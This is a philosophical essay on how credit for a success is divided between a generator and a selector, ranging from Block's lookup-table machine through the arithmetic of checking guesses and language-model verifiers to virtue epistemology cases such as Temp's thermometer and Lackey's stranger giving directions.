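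If this is right, a machine that answers well on whatever its judges bring up almost certainly isn't reading out replies that its programmers chose one by one. This holds only if the judges choose their questions freely. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared for. The transcript looks impressive to anyone who doesn't know how the questioner picked the questions.

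Block suggested a machine that needs less storage because it combines a modest number of stored conversations with a few tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words such as "father" and turns the user's own sentences into questions. Such a machine might do as well as many people, who get bored or stop listening. But these tricks save storage by constructing some replies during the conversation, so the programmers no longer choose every reply individually.

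Others would rather change the definition of intelligence, so that a machine has to converse sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block seems right to answer that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside the machine. Shieber shows that behaviour can be very good evidence about the inside.

It isn't good evidence about the next room, however. A person who is listening to the judge's questions needs no list.

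### Choosing in advance and choosing live

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio. A radio also emits sensible replies that don't come from its own intelligence, but the person at the other end has to hear the questions, and Block's programmers never do. He concludes that his machine has a capacity that the radio lacks. He also considers programmers who keep adding to the tape during the conversation, and holds that the machine is still the one responding as long as they don't see what the judge types. So he credits the machine with the action, in a thin sense of "action", and the programmers with the intelligence. In the old fraudulent "machines" that had a person hidden inside to answer the questions, the hidden person gets credit for both.

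Susan Wolf's android is closer to the fraud. It looks and behaves like a human being, but a programmer decides its every thought and movement, from day to day or even from moment to moment. Wolf thought that gratitude and resentment towards it would be irrational, because it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of the programmer. Don Berkich replies, in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, that this person is really an operator, because to keep the android passing for human he would have to know what it was seeing and hearing and respond at once. The android would then be a remotely operated vehicle. Berkich therefore thinks it makes perfect sense to resent the android's pranks, since they are the operator's pranks.

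Wolf and Berkich may disagree less than it seems. Wolf denies that the android itself is a responsible being, and Berkich agrees that the responsible being is whoever controls it.

A live selector has much less work to do than a team choosing replies in advance. He needs about 50 replies for an hour's conversation, while the team needs one for every branch of the tree. He can also talk about this morning's news. Block admits that his machine could not, but points out that its programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who hasn't heard any. However, the android stops when its operator leaves, while Block's machine will keep producing its programmers' puns long after they have gone.

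None of this seems to affect who deserves credit for the replies. In both cases, someone picked each reply because it suited that point in the conversation, and the device that delivered it did nothing to make it suitable. But an operator is talking to this particular judge and can be trying to console or deceive her. A programmer who stored the same words years earlier meant them for anyone who might type that question, much as someone writing a standard letter means it for whoever receives it.

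Selection in advance can also leave someone's agency intact. Suppose Peacocke's neurophysiologist draws up a table of the nerve impulses that go with each intention, installs it in a device and plays no further part. The device now looks a lot like a prosthesis. The patient still decides whether to raise an arm, and the table determines how to raise it, whereas Block's tape determines what the machine says.

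Peacocke combined live control with advance selection in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagined a computer on Mars that controls a human-looking body by radio, like a marionette. The computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals about what a typical human being would do, given any past history and any present stimulation. The marionette therefore behaves as a person would in any circumstances, but Peacocke denied that it has beliefs or desires. Its instructions arrive live, although whoever supplied the conditionals fixed their content beforehand. Moving the computer from Mars into the marionette's skull would hardly change who deserves the credit. The result would resemble the robot Block describes when he extends his argument beyond typed conversation. He argues that the extension is possible because an intelligent being could have senses that deliver only finitely many signals,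 such as camera-like eyes that send the brain pictures made of black and white dots.

Hanoch Ben-Yami argued in 2005 that Block had misdiagnosed his own example, and that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. A machine that only types can't do many of the things people do with language, such as passing the salt when asked. But the marionette can pass the salt, so anyone who wants to keep the diagnosis purely behavioural has to find something else that it does wrong.

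Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that a being of this kind would have a mind. In his version, a computer controls a human body using an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each sheet gives a response to every possible pattern of stimulation, along with the number of the sheet to open next. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that such a system is static, since its makers wrote everything down in advance and only the active entry changes. Pelczar replies that the choice of sheet depends on what has happened to the body so far. He also asks us to imagine a demon who, before Pelczar was born, wrote down in a notebook every way in which his brain could respond to anything. That obviously wouldn't prevent Pelczar from having a mind. He thinks it also wouldn't matter if his brain could not change its own state and the demon moved it from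 each state to the next by following the notebook.

The second demon is a neurophysiologist who never stops intervening. If Peacocke's exclusion clause is correct, Pelczar would never raise his own arm again, since his intentions would affect his movements only through the demon's intentions. He could still have a mind, which is consistent with the clause. But credit for his philosophy would depend on how the notebook came to contain it. The first demon only recorded what Pelczar's brain could do unaided, so the arguments remain Pelczar's. If the second demon chose the entries because they made good arguments, then the arguments seem to be the demon's, whatever is going on in Pelczar's mind as he types them.

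### Programs that work out their replies

Wolf's programmer and Block's both choose the particular things their machines do, which most programmers don't. An obvious objection to Block is that people design and program every machine, so by his reasoning the intelligence any machine exhibits would belong to the people who made it.

Block replies that he never relied on such a general principle. If people ever make an intelligent machine, he says, they will presumably do it by building in general ways of learning and solving problems. The machine's intelligence will then be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own however skillfully the parents produced it. But when his listing machine makes a clever pun, the programmers have already thought of that pun and included it. They might say of a colleague, "Jones thought of that pun—he is so clever."

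A multiplication table and a pocket calculator show the same contrast on a small scale. Whoever compiled the table knew that 7 × 8 is 56 and wrote it down, while the calculator's designers had probably never considered 7,919 × 6,841. A misprint in the table makes one entry wrong, but a mistake in the calculator's method of carrying would spoil countless answers that nobody had thought about. How far a mistake spreads is a fairly good test of whether designers have chosen a machine's outputs or only a way of reaching them, and by this test Block's reply succeeds.

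The reply doesn't settle when a machine becomes intelligent, though. If a user types "You don't agree with me", ELIZA can answer, "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" The program assembles that question from the user's words, so Weizenbaum need never have thought of it. Block still calls ELIZA "totally without intelligence". He thinks that intelligence takes a certain "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much about what that is. We can credit a machine for a narrow task without knowing what intelligence requires. A calculator can get its products right because it has the power to multiply, without being intelligent at all.

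Some lookup tables also have entries that no person chose. Chess programs use tables that record the result of perfect play from every position with seven or fewer pieces. Consulting one is about as mindless as searching Block's tape, but other programs computed the entries by working backwards from the final positions. If a chess program wins an endgame by using such a table, the power that explains its good moves belongs to the program that made the table.

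Berkich sets out an argument that would rule out all machine agency. He reasons that an agent needs original agency, and that anything people have designed and programmed can have only agency derived from them. In his example, a paranoid survivalist named Ted rigs a gun with string to fire when his door opens. Ted later builds an armed robot that compares faces with a database of friends, and adds a new friend whenever Ted opens the door and talks normally with someone. One day it shoots a substitute postman. Berkich thinks the robot's agency is as derivative as the string's, and that Ted is the person to lock up. He says the same applies to machines that learn from rewards and punishments, whose agency would come from whoever rewards and punishes them.

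He is right that Ted is the one to lock up, but the person to blame for a machine's actions need not get the credit for its successes. Ted is responsible for the postman's death even though he never decided that this man should die. The robot, unlike the string, can recognise people. When it correctly recognises the regular postman on a dark morning, its own ability to compare faces explains the success, even if Ted is bad with faces and never foresaw the occasion.

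Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, is more sympathetic to machines. He answers an early argument by Lynne Rudder Baker that computers can't act, because acting requires intentions and an intention involves thinking of oneself in the first person, as in "I shall do A". Berkich imagines a caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree, and who would lose precious seconds if he first had to think, "I shall climb this tree". Baker herself later recognised a simpler kind of agency in infants and dogs, and denied that being made for a purpose makes artefacts deficient. If she was right to change her mind, the fact that a machine was designed doesn't settle whether it can act.

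### Language models

Nobody writes out a language model's replies beforehand, so Block's point about the programmers doesn't directly apply. Shieber's method gives a rough estimate of how long a message a model could answer from a memorised list alone. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and a list that used all of them would cover messages only up to about 44 characters, or nine words. A model that copes with most longer messages must therefore be constructing its replies somehow. It can still have memorised particular passages, and when it repeats one, the credit belongs to whoever wrote it.

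People still use Block's argument to warn against inferring intelligence from performance. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) uses it against the idea that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, since a large enough lookup table could in principle do them too. Pelczar thinks such tables are of little practical interest because they wouldn't fit into the universe. He is more interested in neural networks that might soon match a brain's inputs and outputs while working quite differently inside, and he thinks these would have minds. He reports that Block now stresses the brain's electrochemical signalling, a more demanding standard than the "richness" of 1981.

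Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, puts the emphasis back on output. People who judge a conversation normally can't see the processing behind it, and he thinks that if a language model met every criterion for intelligence through statistical "donkey work", that work would be sufficient. By that reasoning, Block's machine would seem to count as intelligent too, if it could exist. But Rapaport is mainly describing how people come to treat something as intelligent, and he thinks they are often too quick to do so. They can also be right that there is intelligence behind a reply but wrong about whose it is. A stored list, a hidden operator and a program that works out its own answers could all produce the same sentence, so a judge who wants to know whom to credit has to find out how the sentence was chosen.

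## A guesser whose correct guesses are picked out

Whether a guesser deserves credit when a checker keeps only her correct guesses depends partly on whether they came from skill or luck, and partly on how many wrong guesses the checker threw away.

### Skill and luck

In 1994 Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed that a person is skilled to some degree at doing A in a certain way if and only if she has a greater propensity than chance would give her to do A in that way, given that she intends to and the situation is suitable. Shepherd (2021) discusses this definition at length in *The Shape of Agency*.

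The comparison with chance matters because some tasks are hard to fail. In an example that Mele and Moser credit to Michael Costa, Mike will win $20 if his next roll of two fair dice is anything but a double six. He throws the dice, hoping to win, and gets a seven. His chance of success was 35 in 36, or about 97% (Shepherd's figure of 92% is too low). Even so, Mele and Moser call his success statistically reliable luck. They deny that he avoided the double six intentionally, because he had no control over which sides landed face up.

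The typist in the OWL puzzle is in a similar position once her friend sits down beside her. Anyone who knew about the arrangement could predict that the pair would succeed. But Mele and Moser require an agent's success to be predictable because she reliably controls whether she succeeds, and the typist's success is predictable because of what her friend knows. So their analysis gives a reason to deny that she solved the puzzle intentionally.

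In a 2005 study, Thomas Nadelhoffer gave participants a case in which someone prevents a nuclear reactor from exploding by guessing a computer's ten-digit password. If every code is equally likely, the chance of guessing correctly is one in ten billion. According to Quillien's *Luck and intentional action*, the participants judged that the guesser had intentionally prevented the explosion.

They might not have said that he intentionally typed the right code, though. In another case Quillien discusses, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison. Box eight opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan intentionally killed Bill but deny that she intentionally opened box eight, although the two events were equally likely.

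Quillien's explanation is that people ask whether the result happened because the agent wanted it. If Joan had not wanted Bill dead, she would have left the lever alone and he would have lived. But if she had wanted to open box three, she would have pulled the same lever, and box eight might have opened anyway. Quillien concedes that current models of this kind of reasoning do not easily explain the verdict about the reactor. But if people judge the typist as they judge Joan, they may say she solved the puzzle intentionally but did not type OWL intentionally.

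Other experiments suggest that these verdicts are a poor guide to ability. In Quillien's first study, 198 people read about a man who fires a rifle and hits either a bull's-eye or his aunt, whom he wants to kill for her money. Participants were much less willing to say that he hit the bull's-eye intentionally when he was a bad shot who got lucky, but his lack of skill made far less difference when he killed his aunt. They were also more willing to say that he knew how to kill his aunt than that he knew how to hit the bull's-eye. An aunt may be easier to hit, but people's disapproval may also affect what they say about his skill.

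Mele distinguishes the simple ability to do something, which doing it once is enough to prove, from the ability to do it intentionally. The man at the reactor had only the simple ability, because he typed the right code without knowing which code was right. Credit requires something closer to the ability to act intentionally.

Shepherd doubts that reliable control can amount to more than a high rate of success. He compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. Nash might say that he sometimes misses even after taking a deep breath, concentrating and doing everything else he can. By then he can no more change his chances than Mike can. So a miss may not mean that Nash failed to use his ability properly, just as a double six would not be Mike's fault. Shepherd concludes that "reliability is the most we can require", and sees no obvious reason to treat the dice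 differently.

Shepherd rejects the answer that control means being able to raise the chance of success, because of an example from Joshua Gert. In it, someone triggers a device that has a 92% chance of killing another person. The killer can't change that chance, but if the victim dies, the killer has obviously killed him intentionally.

Shepherd admits that his view of Mike is unintuitive, and Mike and Nash do seem to differ in a way their success rates don't show. Nash could miss nearly every time if he decided to, but Mike would still get a double six only once in 36 throws, even if he decided to throw one. Mike controls whether he throws, as the killer controls whether the device goes off, but what he wants has no effect on how the dice land. Shepherd's own account of control requires an agent's behaviour to match her plans "repeatedly and flexibly", and Mike's throws are not flexible.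 Reliability may be all we can ask of Nash when he is trying to score, but part of his skill is that he can change the result by trying to do something else.

Choosing between gambles can also make a success seem more intentional. Ericson and colleagues (2023) asked people about characters who want a pink gumball from a machine that dispenses one at random. When a character got a pink gumball from a mostly pink machine, people were more likely to say she did so intentionally if she had chosen that machine over a mostly grey one than if it was the only machine there. She couldn't control which gumball came out in either case, but choosing the mostly pink machine had improved her odds.

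### The arithmetic of selection

Let p be the chance that a single guess is correct, and suppose that the guesser makes N independent guesses. The chance that they are all wrong is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one is correct is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Researchers also call coverage pass@N. A perfect checker accepts every correct guess and nothing else, so the success rate with one equals the coverage. A guesser who is right once in a hundred tries will succeed about 95% of the time if she has 300 tries and a perfect checker.

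Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose that a checker accepts a correct guess with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and that the pair hands in the first guess it accepts. The chance that it accepts any given guess is a = tp + f(1 − p). The chance that it accepts something within N tries is then 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ, and the chance that an accepted guess is correct is tp/a. Multiplying the two gives

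success = [1 − (1 − a)ᴺ] × (tp/a)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula for a pair that picks at random among all the accepted guesses. Such a pair has the same chance of success.

A checker with t = 0.95 and f = 0.01 accepts 95% of correct guesses and only 1% of wrong ones. But if p = 0.01, there are 99 wrong guesses for every correct one, so each try has a 0.0095 probability of producing an accepted correct guess and a 0.0099 probability of producing an accepted wrong one. After 300 tries, the checker has almost certainly accepted a guess, but there is only a 49% chance that this guess is right. More guesses don't help, because the probability of success can never exceed tp/a, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling.

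| Chance that one guess is correct | Guesses | Success with a perfect checker | Success with t = 0.95, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 97% | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 300 | almost 100% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6.9 billion | 50% | about 1 in 105 million |

The imperfect checker does almost as well as the perfect one after ten guesses, when the main problem is still that there may be no correct guess to find. Its mistakes matter much more after 300 guesses. If the guesser is right half the time, the checker's mistakes hardly matter.

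When the checker accepts a guess, the odds that the guess is correct go up by a factor of t/f, here 95. Odds of 1 to 99 become 95 to 99, and even odds become 95 to 1. A guess at the reactor code starts at one in ten billion, so a factor of 95 barely helps, and this checker would usually accept a wrong code within the first few hundred tries. For an accepted code to have about an even chance of being correct, the checker would have to accept wrong codes only about once in ten billion times. The reactor's computer can do this easily because it compares each attempt with a stored copy of the code. Even so, someone who guesses at random once a second would need about 220 years for an even chance of success.

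A checker can also lower the success rate. With only one guess, the success rate is tp, which is at most p, because the checker can reject a correct answer but can't supply another. Iyengar reports that an AI agent that repairs software fixed 32.5% of the problems in a test set with one attempt at each, but 25.1% when a language model had to approve the repairs first.

If the checker is perfect and p is above zero, anyone who keeps guessing will eventually succeed, so what matters is how many resources that takes. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies the case where checking takes many resources but each candidate also has an unreliable score that takes few to compute. If we know how the scores relate to correctness, the best policy is to check a candidate only when its chance of being correct is above a break-even value. The paper's method doesn't require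 this knowledge. It generates larger and larger batches and checks the candidates with the highest scores. Compared with the most efficient fixed plan that solved every problem, it used 2.9 times fewer resources on competition mathematics and 5.5 times fewer on competition programming.

Their method also solved every problem, but they had included only problems for which the generator had already produced at least one correct candidate. The result is therefore not evidence that the generator was good at these problems. They were measuring how efficiently a search could find a correct candidate.

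### Three measures of credit

These formulas give the chance that the pair succeeds, but they don't show how to divide the credit. A guesser who is right once in a hundred tries has a 1% chance of success alone, and a checker with nothing to check never succeeds. Together they can succeed 95% of the time. Nearly all of that success depends on both of them, so we can't find either one's share by subtracting what the other could do alone.

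The simplest measure of what the generator contributes is its single-try rate, p. This fits the idea that abilities come in degrees. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, describes recent theories on which an ability is more fallible the more liable it is to fail. Training that makes a guesser right more often raises p, but allowing more tries raises only coverage. Someone who is right half the time reaches 97% coverage in five guesses, and someone who is right once in a hundred tries gets close to that in about 300. Only the first would often succeed without a checker.

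But p depends on how hard the task is as well as on the guesser's skill. Mike avoids a double six 97% of the time without any skill, while a mathematician whose ideas for proving a hard theorem work once in a hundred tries may be among the best in the world.

We can correct for this by comparing p with b, the success rate of someone who guesses blindly. The ratio p/b is a numerical version of Mele and Moser's comparison with chance. It is exactly 1 for Mike and for the typist. An engineer at the reactor who remembers the first eight digits of the code and guesses the last two is right once in a hundred tries, which is 100 million times better than blind guessing.

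This measure is hard to apply because we have to decide what counts as blind. If the typist uses only three-letter English words, of which there are roughly a thousand, she does about 18 times better than someone who types letters at random, even though she still knows nothing about this puzzle. Similarly, almost all of a mathematician's advantage over someone hitting keys at random would come from being able to write sentences. The measure also barely registers skill on easy tasks. A cheat who could make dice land however he liked would avoid a double six every time, which is only 1.03 times better than Mike.

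We could instead try to measure what the selector contributes. If one guess in 1/p is correct, then picking it out takes about log₂(1/p) bits of information. That is 1 bit for someone who is right half the time, 6.6 bits for someone who is right once in a hundred tries, and 33.2 bits for someone who guesses the whole reactor code. This is only an illustration and not an established measure of credit, but it fits neatly with the comparison with blind guessing:

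log₂(1/b) = log₂(p/b) + log₂(1/p)

The left side is the information needed to pick the answer out of all the possibilities. The engineer supplies 26.6 of the code's 33.2 bits by remembering eight digits and leaves the other 6.6 to the computer. The typist supplies none of OWL's 14.1 bits.

These figures don't measure shares of the credit. The computer does the same thing whether it supplies 6.6 bits or 33.2, so counting bits would give it more credit when the generator is worse. The number of bits also depends only on how much the selector has to rule out, not on how hard it is to tell right from wrong. A padlock that opens only for OWL supplies as many bits as a friend who recognises the answer because he once worked it out, even though the padlock cannot solve puzzles.

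The formula also gives the number of bits the task requires from a selector, but a particular selector may supply fewer. Acceptance by the imperfect checker raises the odds that a guess is right by a factor of 95, or log₂(95) ≈ 6.6 bits. A guesser with p = 0.01 needs almost exactly that many, so about half of the accepted guesses are right. For the reactor code, the checker supplies more than 26 bits too few.

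The comparison with blind guessing seems the most useful of the three for assigning credit, provided the baseline suits the task. It can show that a generator has an ability even when it usually fails. The single-try rate then measures how well the generator would have done without the selector. To find out whether the selector has its own ability, we have to look at how it tells right answers from wrong ones.

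All of these measures require some estimate of p, which is hard to get if we see only the guesses that the checker kept. Suppose someone types the right reactor code at the first attempt, and we had thought there was one chance in a million that he had seen it. The odds are now about 10,000 to 1 that he had, because a lucky guess was so much less likely. The philosophers rule this out in their example by stipulating that he guessed. But if he had secretly made 6.9 billion attempts, we would learn almost nothing from his success, since a blind guesser would succeed half the time with that many. A report of a success that omits the failures therefore leaves out most of the evidence about who deserves the credit.

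### The gap in language models

Researchers who test language models often report the failures, because they draw many answers to each question and mark all of them. But Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, points out that many studies treat a question as solved if any one of, say, 100 answers is correct. Users normally receive one answer, so high coverage, meaning many questions solved in this sense, is of little use to them unless something can pick out the correct answer.

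*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation–verification gap as the difference between coverage and the success rate after selection. This gap can be very large. Iyengar analysed 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Coverage reached 98%, but success stayed near 43% when the selector took the most common answer. So on more than half of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but gave some wrong answer more often.

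Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Many problems of this kind have a small whole number as the answer, so a model that tries enough numbers will eventually produce the right one. Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a solution.

The same data show that an average single-try rate can mislead. The model was right on 27% of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, that rate would give 96% coverage after ten tries. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A few more attempts make little difference on those problems and are mostly unnecessary on the easy ones.

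Taking the most common answer is an unusual kind of selection because it relies entirely on the generator's own tendencies and brings in no outside knowledge of the problem. If the model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer will be the right one. That success seems to be the model's own, in a way that the typist's is not, because whoever counts the answers doesn't need to understand any mathematics.

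Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how much selection could improve without an answer key. They drew 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger model, and had 33 other models evaluate them. Some were reward models, which score answers numerically, and others were language models prompted to act as judges. None was very reliable. The researchers' system, Weaver, discards the worst models and turns the scores from the rest into yes-or-no votes. It then estimates each model's accuracy, mainly from how often the models agree with one another, and gives the more accurate ones more weight. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions.

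The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on one mathematics test and three tests of general and scientific knowledge.

| Method of selection | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
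| Perfect checker | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver reduced the average gap from 19.7 percentage points under majority voting to 4.2. It also slightly outperformed o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that averaged 86.7% with one answer per question. The best current models do far better on such tests, but the comparison still matters for credit. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this kind of selection as a way to improve a language model's capabilities, but Weaver left Llama's single-try rate unchanged at 68.4%. Credit for the other 19 points belongs to a system that includes dozens of other models, some as large as Llama.

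Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, so someone who picked letters at random would almost certainly include the right one in 100 tries. Llama's coverage in the perfect-checker row was only 81%, because it gave wrong answers every time on the remaining questions. With a perfect checker, random guessing would therefore score higher than the model. But the model is right 42.9% of the time on the first try, compared with 25% for random guessing, and coverage doesn't show this ability. A perfect checker for a multiple-choice test is just the answer key, and as Emadi notes, there is no answer key once people are using a system to answer new questions.

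Real selectors are often much weaker than the imperfect checker in the earlier example. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on another set of answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. One acceptance therefore raises the odds that an answer is correct by a factor of only about 1.8, which is less than one bit of evidence. Collecting more verdicts hardly helped, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine raised acceptance of wrong answers to 53% and changed the final success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine verdicts raised success by up to 4.8 points.

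A checker's error rate can also depend on whose work it is checking. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with tests that a correct program should pass. Iyengar used more thorough tests to find wrong programs that had passed the original tests. The original tests accepted about 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in step with the model's ability to write correct programs, probably because better programmers make subtler mistakes. If the checker gives scores, a stricter threshold for the stronger model can remove this effect, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust. So we can't simply assign p to the generator and f to the checker, because f also depends on the generator.

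## An archer whose arrow is put back on course

Someone with a high success rate probably has an ability, but that ability may not explain every success. Even an excellent archer can hit the target by luck. Philosophers of knowledge are interested in such cases because many of them think knowledge is a kind of success. On their theory, a person knows something only if she believes the truth because of her own ability.

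Ernest Sosa calls a shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. *Epistemic Explanations*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of Sosa's books, describes a shot that is accurate and adroit but not apt. An archer shoots skilfully, an unexpected wind blows the arrow off course, and a second wind blows it back. She hits the target, but mostly because of the second wind.

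Sosa applies the same terms to beliefs. A belief is accurate if it is true, and adroit if it comes from a stable disposition to reach the truth about such things. He says knowledge is apt belief. The typist who produces OWL at random is accurate but not adroit, while an expert whose well-reasoned guess is wrong is still adroit. When the typist's friend judges that OWL is the answer, his judgement is apt, since he gets it right because he knows the answer.

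Skill can include choosing which attempts to make. In the 3:16 AM interview *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa points out that hunters can choose their shots, whereas archers in a competition have little choice. A hunter who lets the difficult deer go is using her own judgement, so a high success rate is to her credit. If a guide tells her when to shoot, some of that credit belongs to the guide.

The theory offers a solution to a problem that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963: a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, gives the example of Roddy, who looks into a field and believes there is a sheep in it. He is looking at a sheep-shaped object, but a real sheep happens to be standing behind it. Sosa would say that Roddy's eyesight explains why he has this belief but not why it is correct. The typist's friend, in contrast,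 explains why the output is correct but not why it was produced.

### How much of the explanation

John Greco has a different account of "because". In *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2004), he argues that when we say someone knows something, we mean to give her credit for getting it right. He thinks she deserves this credit only if her reliable cognitive character is a salient part of what caused her to believe the truth. Which causes are salient depends on what is normal and on what we want to find out. For instance, fire investigators usually blame the wiring rather than the oxygen, but they would blame the oxygen in a laboratory that is supposed to contain none.

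Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, defends a similar theory but drops salience, because he thinks the rules for it are as hard to explain as knowledge itself. He also worries that salience varies with people's interests, which is a particular problem for dividing credit between a generator and a selector. We notice a friend who checks every string because he is unusual. In a profession where someone checks everybody's work, the checker would become part of the background, and the person who produced the work would seem to deserve more of the credit, even though her ability would be the same in both cases.

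Riggs instead says that a success is to someone's credit if it is attributable to her as an agent, and that it is less attributable to her the more it was a matter of luck for her. A grandmaster who beats a nine-year-old beginner at chess deserves no praise, but the win is clearly attributable to him. The typist's right string isn't attributable to her, because she typed it by chance. Once her friend sits down, though, the pair's success is no longer luck. So we need to know what happens to the credit when a second person removes the luck.

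### The broken thermometer

In Pritchard's best-known case, Temp checks the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. Unknown to him, the thermometer is broken and fluctuates randomly within a range. But someone hidden in the room controls the thermostat, and whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, this helper sets the room to the temperature it shows. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true, and he has no reason to suspect anything.

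Pritchard thinks that Temp doesn't know the temperature because his beliefs have the wrong direction of fit. A person who knows the temperature has beliefs that follow the facts, but in this room the helper changes the temperature to match the thermometer. Pritchard rules out luck as the reason because Temp's beliefs are "safe", meaning that they could not easily have been false.

The puzzle could work the same way. Suppose the typist enters strings into a padlock, and her friend secretly resets the combination each time to whatever she has just typed. She opens the lock every time, without any skill at finding combinations. In the original puzzle, he left the answer alone and waited for a string that matched it. In both cases he makes the string and the answer match, so we can learn almost nothing about the typist from a success rate near 100%.

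Pritchard says that the correctness of Temp's beliefs has nothing to do with his abilities. That seems a little too strong, because the helper matches the room to the thermometer, not to Temp's beliefs. If Temp misread 19 degrees as 16, he would be wrong, so his eyesight helps explain why his belief is true. But he can only read the dial, and the dial is a guide to the temperature only because the helper adjusts the room to match it.

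Pritchard also describes a case with no second person, in which Alvin has a brain lesion that causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. Like Temp's beliefs, this one is bound to be true but isn't knowledge, since Alvin is right despite his cognitive abilities. Pritchard concludes that knowledge has to meet two separate conditions. The belief must be safe, and the person's safe success must be "to a significant degree creditable" to her own cognitive agency. Temp and Alvin meet only the first condition.

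### Directions from a stranger

In Temp's case the second person seems to take away knowledge, though we usually get knowledge from other people. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, describes Morris, who has just arrived at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. She knows the city extremely well and tells him the tower is two blocks east. He believes her at once. Lackey thinks that Morris now knows where the tower is, but that he is right because of her cognitive ability, not his own.

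Morris and the stranger are like the typist and her friend with the abilities reversed. The stranger gives the directions and knows what she is talking about, while Morris, who only has to accept or reject them, can hardly tell good directions from bad ones.

Lackey contrasts Morris with Fiona, who sees a barn while driving. It is the only real barn in the area, because the local farmers, wanting to seem prosperous, have surrounded it with façades that look just like barns from the road. Most epistemologists deny that Fiona knows she is looking at a barn, because she could so easily have been looking at a façade. Yet her eyesight explains her true belief much better than anything Morris did explains his.

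Lackey argues that this creates a dilemma for the theory that knowledge is creditable true belief. If the standard for credit is high enough to exclude Fiona, it also excludes Morris and much of what people ordinarily learn from others. If it is low enough to include Morris, it also includes Fiona, so the theory no longer explains why lucky true beliefs aren't knowledge.

Some invented figures show how much Morris depends on his surroundings. Suppose 90 out of 100 passers-by would give him correct directions. If he believes everyone, he will be right 90% of the time. If he can spot half of the people who would mislead him, and turns nobody else away, he will be right in 90 cases out of 95, or about 95%. In a city where only 10 out of 100 would give correct directions, he would be right only about 18% of the time with the same ability. Fiona is in a place like the second city. As Lackey says,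 the difference between her and Morris lies in the environment and not in their efforts or faculties.

One could reply that abilities depend on the environment. According to *Achieving Knowledge*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a later book by Greco, he thinks of an intellectual ability as a stable disposition to form mostly true beliefs in a given environment. Fiona might then have no ability to recognise barns among façades. Pritchard objects that we don't normally divide abilities so finely. A pianist in a room that could flood at any moment has the same ability to play as anywhere else, so long as the water stays out. Similarly, Fiona could easily have been looking at a façade, but she was looking at a real barn.

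### Sharing the credit

Riggs tries to escape the dilemma by denying that Morris knows. He calls it "terrible epistemic practice" to believe whatever a random stranger says. If someone then asked Morris the way, he could reasonably answer that somebody had just told him the tower was over there. Morris can walk east on the stranger's word without believing it. Riggs adds that most of us, unlike this version of Morris, notice when people hesitate or look shifty and compare what they say with what we already believe.

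Lackey meant Morris to be somewhat critical, and she agrees that he wouldn't know where the tower was if he would have believed a drunk, or someone who told him it was in France. But being able to rule out such people doesn't explain why he is right about the two blocks. If knowledge required him to be able to tell honest, competent adults from plausible liars, we would also lose much of what we know from other people. A passenger on a plane wouldn't know that the woman in the next seat is called Amanda when she introduces herself, and a student starting physics wouldn't gain knowledge from the teacher, because neither can tell whether the speaker is reliable.

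Greco and Riggs both argue that credit can be shared. Greco says that credit for cooperative success is not "swamped by the outstanding performance of others", as long as one's own efforts and abilities are appropriately involved. Riggs imagines a fast river carrying a child towards him. He waits for a moment and lifts the child out. The river contributed more to the rescue than he did, but he still saved the child, because he did enough.

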